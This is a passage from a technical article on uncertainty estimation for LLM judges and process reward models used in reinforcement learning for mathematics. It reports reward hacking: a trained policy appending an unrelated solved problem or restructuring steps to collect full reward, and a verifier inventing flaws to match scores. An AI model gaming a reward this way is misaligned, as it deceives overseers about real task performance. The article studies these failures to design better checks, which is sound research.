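E is the verdict, and the aleatoric part is the entropy that remains within each critique, averaged over critiques. Four invented sets of ten critiques show how the split works, in bits:

| Probability of "error" in each critique | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten at 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| five at 0 and five at 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
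| three at 0.99 and seven at 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| all ten at 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If ten critiques each give a step a 50% chance of being right, the whole bit of entropy in their average counts as aleatoric. If five give it 100% and five give it 0%, the average is still 50%, but the whole bit comes from their disagreement and counts as epistemic.

Discarding steps by total uncertainty improved F1 the most. Epistemic uncertainty was almost as good, and aleatoric uncertainty was weaker but still better than chance. Ye and colleagues concluded that most of the mistakes they could identify came from gaps in the judge's knowledge rather than from noisy labels.

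That result may be partly arithmetic. If each critique nearly determines the verdict, as in the third row of the table, the aleatoric part is close to zero and the epistemic part nearly equals the total, whatever causes the mistakes. Critiques often have this effect. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that written reasoning tends to sharpen a judge's distribution over scores, so the average is close to the most likely score. However, the vote-counting version of CoT Entropy did worse than the full one, which suggests that some of the Qwen judge's verdict probabilities were less extreme and carried information.

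Variation between critiques is also a doubtful measure of what the judge does not know. All ten critiques come from the same weights and differ because of random sampling. Raising the temperature would increase the "epistemic" part, and lowering it to zero would remove that part, without changing what the judge knows.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) apply the labels the other way round. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, variation among one model's answers counts as aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra variation that appears when one compares those answers with other models' answers:

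- **Aleatoric:** 1 − the average similarity between two answers from the same model.
- **Total:** 1 − the average similarity between that model's answers and those of a group of models.
- **Epistemic:** total − aleatoric.

They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To use the same number of samples for both measures, they drew two answers from each model for total uncertainty and ten from a single model for aleatoric uncertainty. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Total uncertainty raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. The gain on grade-school mathematics was small. Discarding the tenth of those answers with the highest total uncertainty left accuracy at 53.3%, while discarding the tenth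 with the highest aleatoric uncertainty left it at 54.0%. The samples were answers to questions rather than verdicts on steps. Correct mathematical solutions can differ a lot in wording, a problem that yes-or-no verdicts would avoid.

Both ways of labelling have some justification. A more capable judge would contradict itself less, and uncertainty that greater ability could reduce is epistemic by the usual definition. Disagreement among critiques is evidence that the judge can't reliably settle the question, but agreement doesn't show that it can, because the judge may hold a stable misconception. Farquhar and colleagues note the same limit for semantic entropy, which detects errors that change with the random seed but doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

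Errors that persist across samples can be common. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one class of errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten resamplings. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the next-token distribution at the final layer, which needs no resampling, did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

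### Repeated verification as a source of training labels

Repeated verdicts can also replace human labels when training a PRM. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then verified every solution 16 times without seeing the answer key. Each verification covered the whole solution, so this took far fewer calls than critiquing every step separately. They labelled each step by majority vote, then took as the training example one verification chosen at random from those that matched the majority on every step. About 63,000 examples remained after filtering.

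To check the labels, Rahman and colleagues annotated 788 steps themselves without seeing the synthetic labels. The majority vote matched their annotations on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single verification. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the data and tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. F1 on this benchmark is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. The PRM scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single verifications.

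The verifier scored 66.4 when given the answer key but only one attempt. Rahman and colleagues explain that the key anchored it on the final answer, so it approved faulty steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that did not. Voting also helped a smaller, 14-billion-parameter verifier, raising its F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

But the majority vote discards the uncertainty. A step with a 9 to 7 vote gets the same label as one with a 16 to 0 vote, so the labels used to train the PRM don't show which steps were disputed.

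The developers of *DeepSeekMath-V2* automated the labelling of whole proofs. Their verifier writes an analysis and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for scores close to theirs:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s the expert's. This reward has a loophole, since a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that do not exist. The developers therefore trained a second-level checker, called a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the analyses. It checks whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the checker's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of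 the scores. The checker supplied those quality ratings itself, so they would miss any misconception that it shared with the verifier.

To label a new proof, the system in *DeepSeekMath-V2* samples n analyses. For every analysis that reports a flaw, it samples m second-level checks and keeps the analysis if most of them confirm it. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are kept, the proof receives that score. If no analysis that reports a flaw is kept, the proof receives a 1. The developers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the paper reports that the labels aligned well with expert judgement but doesn't give a rate of agreement. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) were more cautious and combined agreement among several different models with human audits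 of the resulting labels.

### One objection against many approvals

Rahman and colleagues count votes, while the DeepSeek procedure lets a few confirmed objections outweigh any number of approvals. Which rule works better depends on how often a single critique finds the error. Suppose a proof has a subtle flaw that each critique has a 30% chance of finding. If the critiques are independent, a majority of 15 will find it only 5% of the time, but at least one will find it 99.5% of the time. However, if each critique also has a 5% chance of objecting to a correct proof, rejecting on any single objection would discard 54% of correct proofs.

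In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with rejecting a proof if any verification reports a flaw. On 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, majority voting hardly improved on a single verification, while the stricter rule improved steadily as they added verifications. Their best variant checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first flaw. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

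The value of an objection also depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that their method had rejected but the dataset labels as correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the human graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips and two were nonsense. Of 20 by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. A lone objection from a strong judge is therefore worth examining, but one from a weak judge probably needs a second-level check before it affects the reward.

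Entropy does not depend on which verdict is in the majority. Nine approvals and one objection give 0.47 bits, as do nine objections and one approval, yet in the first case the lone objection may be the only critique that found a real flaw. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the samples that verifiers disagreed about were mostly incorrect, which suggests that judges lean towards acceptance. Some training methods drop rollouts that verifiers disagree about. For any use, it makes sense to record the average verdict alongside the entropy.

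### Errors that all the critiques share

Agreement among verdicts shows that a verifier is consistent, but the verdicts can still be wrong. In an example from Liu (2026), *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory paper. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them, then found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu describes OSVerify as one of the notes' own systems and says the example was selected, so it does not show how often repeated reviews miss an error.

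Using different models as judges might seem to solve the problem, but their errors tend to coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

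n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding judges would hardly help, because with this correlation the formula can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Suppose nine judges vote unanimously on a yes-or-no question with even odds beforehand, and each judge is right 68% of the time, about the average in Kohli's panel. Each independent vote multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by 0.68/0.32, or 2.125. Nine independent votes give odds of about 880 to 1, or 99.9% certainty. If the nine votes are worth only 2.18 independent ones, the odds are about 5 to 1, or 84%. The chance that the unanimous verdict is wrong therefore rises from roughly 1 in 900 to 1 in 6.

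This conversion is rough because the formula describes how much an average of votes fluctuates, not how likely a unanimous vote is to be right. Kohli's direct measurement supports the same conclusion. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Repeating the calculation for three possible labels, with wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong labels, gives 92%, close to the observed 90.9%.

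Several obvious remedies failed. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their average correlation to 0.456. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven developers left 1.93 effective votes, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Weighting judges by accuracy closed little of the gap. The full panel was no better than its best member, except for a 0.2-point lead on one dataset, which was within the noise.

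Kohli's panel did not check mathematics or code step by step, and some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous enough that a "shared error" may be a reasonable reading. Ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors, however. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that averaging scores from different judges of mathematical proofs generally did not beat the best single judge, as one would expect if the judges' errors overlap.

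An average correlation can hide cases where an additional check is useful. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes this objection to Kohli's framework and mentions a system that calls a symbolic solver when five models split 3 to 2. The solver's errors have a different source, so its vote is more useful than a sixth model's. But a rule that calls the solver only on close votes can't catch mistakes on which all the models agree.

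Reinforcement learning makes unanimous mistakes more likely, because the policy can learn to write solutions that cause them. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one of their PRMs, which writes a rationale for each step. The trained model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained against an answer key. Two of the benchmarks have only about 30 questions each, so one extra correct answer moves their scores by more than 3 points, but the PRM-trained model was ahead on all six.

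That success required closing several loopholes. Without rules on output format, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full reward, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the reward included the share of steps marked correct, the policy broke simple operations into many trivial steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step. The reward came from single verdicts, so Rahman and colleagues could not observe whether repeated verdicts would have disagreed. For the appended problems, they might well have agreed, since the PRM would have been judging a correct solution to the wrong problem every time.

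Han (2026) gives a simple theory of such cases in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Let α be the probability that a verifier accepts a particular wrong solution. Some wrong solutions have a low α and fail quickly, while others have a high α and keep passing. If the verifier always accepts correct solutions and a share p₀ of all solutions is correct, then after k acceptances in a row

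P(correct) = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × E[αᵏ])

Han works through an example in which half the solutions are correct, the verifier accepts a wrong one 30% of the time on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong solution is 0.3. If ten verdicts all accept a solution, the probability that it is correct would be 99.9994% if the verdicts were independent, but is 98.2% with the correlation. The chance that the accepted solution is wrong is therefore about 3,000 times higher. Han derived this result mathematically and checked it only on simulated data, but the correlation, its main parameter, is easy to estimate from two verdicts on each of a set of known wrong solutions. Those solutions must come from the policy itself, because a verifier may catch other models' errors and still miss the ones this policy tends to make.

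Sampling more verdicts cannot help with a verifier's blind spot, the wrong solutions it accepts every time. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are correct and 5% of its wrong ones fall in the blind spot. Even if a solution is accepted only when every verdict approves it, 4.8% of accepted solutions are wrong, no matter how many verdicts are sampled. If training shifts the policy until half of its wrong solutions fall in the blind spot, that figure rises to 33%, and the entropy of the verdicts on each of those wrong solutions is still 0.

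## Training process reward models to report how reliable their scores are

Writing ten critiques of every step in a training run takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead train a process reward model (PRM) to output a measure of reliability in the same pass as its score. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 do this for PRMs that forecast success. All four train on labels from N sampled continuations, K of which reach the right answer.

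### What the fraction K/N leaves out

Twelve successes in sixteen continuations are much stronger evidence for a success rate of 0.75 than three in four, but the usual training loss ignores this difference. It is the cross-entropy between the PRM's score p and the fraction q = K/N:

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Both results enter the formula as q = 0.75, so both pull the score towards 0.75 with equal force.

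VisualPRM400K, a dataset of solutions to problems with images, has 16 continuations for each of its 3.17 million steps. Even with 16, the fraction of continuations that succeed is typically off by about 0.11 for a step with a true success rate of 0.75.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* describes a common rule that discards still more of the count by labeling a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. One success in 16 gets the same label as 16 in 16. A step with a true success rate of 0.1 will have no successes in 16 continuations 19% of the time, so its label depends partly on luck. Under this rule, only 3.57% of the steps in VisualPRM400K are labeled as errors.

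The same paper compared PRMs trained on different quarters of the dataset. One quarter contained the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and another favoured solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps. The mixed quarter produced the better PRM, although it had slightly fewer error steps (11.0% against 12.6%). The paper attributes this to the many steps in the low-success quarter that had only one or two successful continuations. The rule labels these steps correct even if the continuations succeeded only by repairing a mistake. A PRM trained on a tenth of the data, chosen for mixed solutions with reliable positive labels, matched one trained on the full dataset. For this kind of PRM, cleaner labels seem to matter more than additional ones.

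### Quantile regression

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that most of the existing PRMs they tested overestimated success, especially on hard problems and for weak policies (a policy here is any model that writes the solutions, whether or not it is being trained). To correct a PRM for a particular policy, they had the policy write eight solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and sampled eight continuations from every partial solution.

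They then gave the PRM three outputs in place of one: the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true value should fall below only a tenth of the time. The training loss, averaged over the three quantiles, is

loss = β × max(0, q − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − q)

where β is the quantile level (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9), r is the prediction for that level and q is the observed fraction. For β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.15 too low has a loss of 0.015, while one that is 0.15 too high has a loss of 0.135. Because overestimates are nine times as costly, the loss is smallest when about 10% of the observed fractions lie below the prediction. For β = 0.5 the two errors cost the same, which gives the median.

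The fine-tuning adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so one pass can return both the old score and the new quantiles. Park and colleagues used the old score to rank solutions and the quantiles to decide how many to sample.

Calibration error here compares predicted success probabilities with measured success rates, rather than confidence in a verdict with the verdict's accuracy. For solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the median prediction of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an error of 0.07 on problems from the AIME competition, down from 0.51 before fine-tuning. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, the error fell from 0.11 to 0.09. The lowest error on AIME was 0.004, for Llama-3.2-1B, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems in a single attempt, so a constant prediction near zero would do about as well.

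Standard rescaling methods, fitted to the same data, did poorly on AIME. Rescaling applies the same correction to every step with the same raw score, whereas fine-tuning can also account for the question type and how far the solution has progressed.

Park and colleagues used the quantiles to set the number of solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

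n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives 4 attempts when p is 0.75, 7 when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. Overestimating p leads to too few attempts, so the rule uses the 10% quantile of the estimate of p, with a limit of 64 attempts. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B reached 62.2% accuracy with 36% of the samples, compared with 64.4% when it always drew 64. With the uncalibrated PRM, the same rule drew about one solution per question, and accuracy was 46.7%, no better than a single attempt. On AIME, the calibrated rule used 91% to 100% of the maximum number of samples, so it saved little.

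The gap between the low and high quantiles is hard to interpret as a measure of the PRM's uncertainty about a step's success rate. If that rate is known to be exactly 0.75, then with eight continuations the 10% quantile of K/N is 0.5 and the 90% quantile is 1. Even a perfect PRM trained on these labels would therefore give an interval from 0.5 to 1, because each label comes from only eight continuations.

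### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression also requires the developer to choose the quantile levels before training, and because the model predicts each level separately, the predicted 50% quantile can be lower than the 10% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems by learning the whole quantile function at once.

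Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, usually measured by squared distance. For distributions on a line, the optimal plan keeps the points in order, so the lowest point moves to the lowest position, the median to the median, and so on. Such a map from a starting distribution to the distribution of success rates therefore gives every quantile of the success rate, and the quantiles cannot cross.

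The method uses two neural networks, f and g, both of which also take the PRM's internal activations h as input. The slope of g with respect to its first input is the map T. The architecture makes g convex in that input, so its slope never decreases and the order of the points is preserved. In one dimension, the standard pair of losses for this setup is

loss for g = average over u of [f(T(u, h), h) − u × T(u, h)]

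loss for f = average over q of f(q, h) − average over u of f(T(u, h), h)

where u is a point from the starting distribution, which Ma and colleagues build from the uncalibrated scores, and q is an observed success fraction. Training f lowers its value at the observed fractions and raises it wherever T currently places points. Training g then moves those points to where f is low, while the product term favours sending larger values of u to larger outputs. The two networks take turns until the mapped points and the observed fractions have similar distributions.

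With the full distribution, the sampling rule can average over the possible values of p instead of relying on one quantile. If p is known to be 0.75, four attempts are enough for a 99% chance of success. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the mean is still 0.75, but the rule requires six attempts.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on the same policies and benchmarks as Park and colleagues. Their MATH figures include questions from the training data, so AIME is the fairer test. Optimal transport reduced the Qwen PRM's Brier score on AIME by 66% on average, compared with 47% for quantile regression. The Brier score here is the average squared gap between the prediction and the measured success rate. But the predictions were still far from calibrated, with a calibration error on AIME between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six policies.

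Park and colleagues reported errors below 0.10 for all six policies on AIME, so this comparison doesn't show that optimal transport beats their method. Ma and colleagues implemented quantile regression by training a linear layer on stored activations to predict 11 quantiles, without fine-tuning the PRM. The uncalibrated errors also differ between the two papers, at 0.77 and 0.51 for R1-Qwen-7B, so the final figures aren't directly comparable.

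Optimal transport can also make a PRM worse. It raised the Brier score of another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, from 0.143 to 0.216 for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH. Ma and colleagues note that calibration cannot recover useful uncertainty estimates from a PRM that ranks solutions unreliably. They also warn that noise from the small number of continuations most affects the extremes of the distribution, where success rates are near zero.

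### BetaPRM

BetaPRM, the model that Li and colleagues propose, accounts for sampling noise by training on the count K instead of the fraction. It has two outputs per step. The mean μ is the usual score, which comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The concentration κ comes from a small additional layer and sets how tightly the predicted distribution clusters around μ. Together they define a Beta distribution with parameters μκ and (1 − μ)κ, whose standard deviation is

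σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution assigns to the observed count. That probability follows the Beta-Binomial formula:

P(K | N) = C(N, K) × B(K + μκ, N − K + (1 − μ)κ) / B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N, and B is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two predictions with the same mean show the effect of κ:

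| μ | κ | σ | μ − σ | Probability of 12 successes in 16 | Probability of 6 successes in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 19.0% | 0.5% |

If 12 continuations succeed, the concentrated prediction has the lower loss, at 1.66 against 2.37. If only 6 succeed, it has the higher loss, at 5.29 against 3.54. High concentration therefore lowers the loss only when the counts usually fall close to the mean. Both predictions have a score of 0.75, but subtracting one standard deviation reduces it to 0.68 for the concentrated prediction and 0.56 for the other. A developer could also apply this penalty to the reward in training.

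κ reflects how much true success rates differ among training steps that are similar in the PRM's representation. This is narrower than what the quantile gap measures, because the formula already accounts for the randomness of 16 draws. Suppose a group of steps all have the same representation. If each has a true success rate of 0.75, the counts vary only through sampling, and minimising the loss pushes κ very high. If the true rates run from 0.5 to 1, the counts vary more and the best-fitting κ is smaller. The loss does not constrain the PRM's outputs for steps unlike any in the training data. A solution with a new flaw could resemble training steps that nearly always succeeded, and would then get a high μ and a high κ.

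A second term in the loss multiplies κ by the gap between μ and K/N, to discourage confidence in predictions that don't match the count. Li and colleagues block this term from changing μ, because it would otherwise pull μ towards the noisy K/N again. Removing the term lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on average when choosing among 16 solutions. But the term is never negative, and sampling noise leaves a gap even when μ is correct, so the term also lowers κ on steps where high confidence would be justified.

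All the experiments used problems with images, because VisualPRM400K was the only public dataset that Li and colleagues knew of with the counts they needed. In the main test, InternVL2.5-8B wrote 16 solutions per problem and a PRM chose one. BetaPRM scored each solution by its average μ, minus a penalty for the share of steps with a high σ. Averaged over four benchmarks, its choices were more accurate than a standard PRM's by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on which of four base models the PRMs were built on.

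They also used σ to decide where to spend compute. The procedure, called Adaptive Computation Allocation, works as follows:

1. Sample four solutions and give each a score, the average of μ − 0.5σ over its steps.
2. Put a range around each score, equal to 0.3 times the solution's average σ in either direction.
3. Stop if the best solution's range lies entirely above all the others.
4. Otherwise take the rival with the highest upper limit. Cut it before the first step where μ − σ is below 0.3, or before its most uncertain step if there is none.
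5. Sample four new continuations from the cut and return to step 2, up to a total of 16 solutions.

Compared with always sampling 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from κ. Li and colleagues ran the same procedure with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven. But the two PRMs also differ in μ, which affects the ranking of solutions. A cleaner test would keep BetaPRM's μ and replace only κ. Li and colleagues also did not check directly whether measured success rates fall within the predicted distributions as often as they should.

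### BayesianPRM

The three methods so far estimate how uncertain a prediction is, but a PRM's error can come from two places. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate them:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here r is the PRM's score for a step, q₁ is the true success rate of the policy that produced the labels, and q₂ is that of the policy now being scored. The first bracket is the PRM's own error, which comes from limited data and imperfect training. The second is the gap between the two policies. For example, if the labelling policy succeeds 75% of the time from some step, the policy being scored succeeds 50% of the time and the PRM outputs 0.80, the total error is 0.30. The PRM's own error accounts for 0.05 of this, and the other 0.25 would remain even if the PRM predicted the labelling policy's success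 rate perfectly.

Qiao and colleagues tested for the second error by applying a PRM to solutions by InternVL2.5-2B, a much weaker policy than those often used to produce PRM labels. The PRM's scores were too high on average, and the overestimate was larger on a benchmark outside the training data.

Their method, BayesianPRM, addresses the two errors in turn. It has 20 output layers, or heads, on one shared model, each of which predicts a success probability. A fixed random network added to each head keeps their predictions from becoming identical. The heads train on 80% of the data with ordinary cross-entropy. A small network then learns from the other 20% how much weight w to give each head on each step, by minimising

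loss = −Σₘ wₘ × log P(K | N, rₘ) + β₁ × KL(w ‖ equal weights)

where rₘ is the prediction of head m. The first term favours heads that make the observed count probable. The KL term measures how far the weights are from equal, and keeps them from concentrating too much on a few heads.

When the number of successes is known, the best weight for each head is proportional to P(K | N, rₘ) raised to the power 1/β₁. Setting β₁ to 1 gives the standard Bayesian answer, but Qiao and colleagues use 0.05, which raises the probability to the 20th power. After 12 successes in 16, a head at 0.75 would have 1.4 times the weight of a head at 0.65 with β₁ at 1, and about 1,700 times the weight with β₁ at 0.05. In effect, each set of 16 continuations is treated as 320. The weights on new steps should be less extreme, because the network must infer them without a count.

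The second stage shifts weight towards low predictions by multiplying each weight by exp(−rₘ/β₂) and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If three heads predict 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, their weighted average is 0.735. With the β₂ of 0.05 that Qiao and colleagues chose, the second stage raises the lowest head's weight to 0.92 and lowers the score to 0.61.

Qiao and colleagues compared the PRMs on four benchmarks with images, using InternVL3-8B as the policy. The averages were:

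| PRM | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | **0.173** | **0.186** | **56.5%** |

BetaPRM chose slightly better solutions than the standard PRM, although its scores were less well calibrated. The calibration measures cover only BetaPRM's mean, so they do not show whether κ was accurate. The differences in accuracy are small given that results on a single benchmark often varied by half a point to a point between training runs. A majority vote over the 16 final answers, with no PRM, gave 54.3%. An equal average of the 20 heads gave 55.4%, so the reweighting added about one point.

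The second stage lowers a score only where the heads differ. Those differences come from the heads' random components and training, so they don't measure the gap between policies. If all 20 heads predict 0.75 for a step from which the current policy succeeds half the time, the score remains 0.75. The heads may often make this error together because they share a base model and labels from the same policies.

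Fresh labels address the gap more directly. In a separate experiment, Qiao and colleagues relabelled the held-out 20% of the data using continuations from InternVL3-8B, the policy they were scoring. With these labels, BayesianPRM's calibration error fell from 0.186 to 0.126. Their version of quantile regression, fine-tuned on the same labels, reached 0.187, about the same as BayesianPRM without them.

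### A policy that changes during training

When a PRM helps to choose among a finished model's solutions, q₂ is fixed and one round of labelling can correct for it, but in reinforcement learning q₂ changes with every update. If a policy succeeds from a certain step 40% of the time when developers collect labels and 70% of the time later in training, a PRM that predicted the old rate perfectly would now be too low by 0.30. BetaPRM would still report a high κ if the old counts were consistent, and BayesianPRM could only lower the score further. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their correction works in one direction and suits cases where overestimation dominates.

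Subtracting the group's average removes the gap from the advantages only if the gap is the same for every solution in the group, and a policy improves unevenly. It may learn to recover from arithmetic slips long before it can recover from a bad choice of method, and the old scores would then undervalue some solutions more than others. The policy's solutions may also become less like the training data, which increases the PRM's own error and adds to the wider loss of verifier accuracy as a policy improves.

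Regular relabelling would help, but it takes a lot of sampling. Park and colleagues used 500 questions, eight solutions per question and eight continuations per step, and report that solutions typically have 20 or more steps. One round therefore requires at least 640,000 continuations for a single policy. A developer could label fewer steps, but the estimates would be noisier.

None of the four papers trained a policy on its PRM's scores, so the results don't show whether these reliability measures would stay informative once a policy began to optimise against them. The papers tested calibration, how well the scores helped choose among sampled solutions and allocate compute, and, for BetaPRM and BayesianPRM, how well they detected faulty steps. Park and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used mathematics in text, the other two papers used problems with images, and none tested code.

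### Likely success and valid reasoning

All four methods estimate the probability of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. In the cable problem, a solution might wrongly state that Hulu and Disney Plus cost 8 dollars together, and the model might correct the figure to 16 dollars in most continuations. If 15 of 16 continuations made this correction and reached the right answer, the faulty step would have a success fraction of 0.94. A PRM that gave the step a high score with low uncertainty would be accurate by the definition it was trained on.

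This matters more as a policy gets better at correcting itself, because it succeeds more often after faulty steps, even though those steps are still wrong. In a proof, a high score for such a step is a false acceptance, and neither the quantiles nor κ would reveal it.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on steps that people had marked as correct or incorrect, using μ − 0.5σ as the score. Its overall F1 differed from a standard PRM's by −0.6 to +1.2 points across the four base models. In Qiao and colleagues' version of the test, BayesianPRM had an F1 of 62.2, compared with 59.8 for a standard PRM.

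## Putting uncertainty into the reward

An uncertainty estimate affects training only if a rule connects it to the reward or the update. A developer can subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the score, give confident scores more weight, leave uncertain rollouts out of the update, or send them to a stronger check. Most published tests of these rules come from human-preference training or medicine and science, so they are indirect evidence of how the rules work in mathematics and code.

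### Four rules applied to one group

Suppose a verifier gives each solution a score r and a standard deviation σ, as BetaPRM does for each step. Rollout A scores 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Rollouts B, C and D score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The rules are:

- Penalty: replace r with r − kσ. Here k is 1.
- Weighting: multiply each advantage by s² / (s² + σ²), where s² is the variance of the group's scores, 0.065 in this case.
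- Removal: if σ is above a threshold, replace r with the average score of the remaining rollouts. Here the threshold is 0.2.
- Escalation: if σ is above the threshold, replace r with the result of a stronger check, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

Each rule gives different advantages under GRPO:

| Rollout | Unadjusted | Penalty | Weighting | Removal | Escalation, A is correct | Escalation, A is wrong |
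|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, σ = 0.3) | +1.18 | +0.57 | +0.49 | 0 | +1.31 | −1.31 |
| B (0.8, σ = 0.05) | +0.78 | +1.33 | +0.76 | +1.60 | +0.61 | +1.49 |
| C (0.4, σ = 0.05) | −0.78 | −0.69 | −0.76 | −0.53 | −0.79 | +0.09 |
| D (0.3, σ = 0.05) | −1.18 | −1.20 | −1.13 | −1.07 | −1.14 | −0.26 |

The penalty lowers A's score to 0.6 and B's to 0.75, so B now ranks above A, as it would for any k above 0.4. Subtracting the variance σ² instead, again with a multiplier of 1, would leave A slightly ahead at 0.81 against 0.798, so a multiplier tuned for one formula doesn't carry over to the other.

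Penalties and weights also treat uncertain rejections differently. If D's standard deviation were 0.3, the penalty would cut its score from 0.3 to 0, treating doubt about the rejection as further evidence against the solution. Weighting would shrink D's negative advantage towards zero, which is more sensible if the verifier may have rejected a correct solution.

A developer can also apply the weight to the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a reciprocal discount, which shrinks a score smoothly as uncertainty grows. For example, dividing each score by 1 + σ gives 0.69 for A and 0.76 for B. Unlike a large penalty, this discount can't turn a positive score negative, but both methods count uncertainty against the solution.

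Removal gives A an advantage of zero. It also changes the other advantages, because they are now measured against an average of 0.5 rather than 0.6. Escalation is the only rule that adds information about whether A is correct, but it mixes two scales. If A fails the check, its 0 lowers the average to 0.375, and C gets a small positive advantage although the verifier scored it only 0.4.

If a fifth rollout, H, exploits the verifier and scores 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01, its unadjusted advantage is +1.05, the highest in the group. Weighting leaves it at +1.04. The penalty raises it to +1.43 and removal raises it to +1.40, because both rules lower or remove the score of A, the next-highest rollout. Escalation sends only A to the stronger check, and H's advantage is then +0.91 if A is correct and +1.34 if A is wrong. None of the rules acts on H itself, and three of the five outcomes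 reinforce it more strongly than using no rule.

### How large a penalty should be

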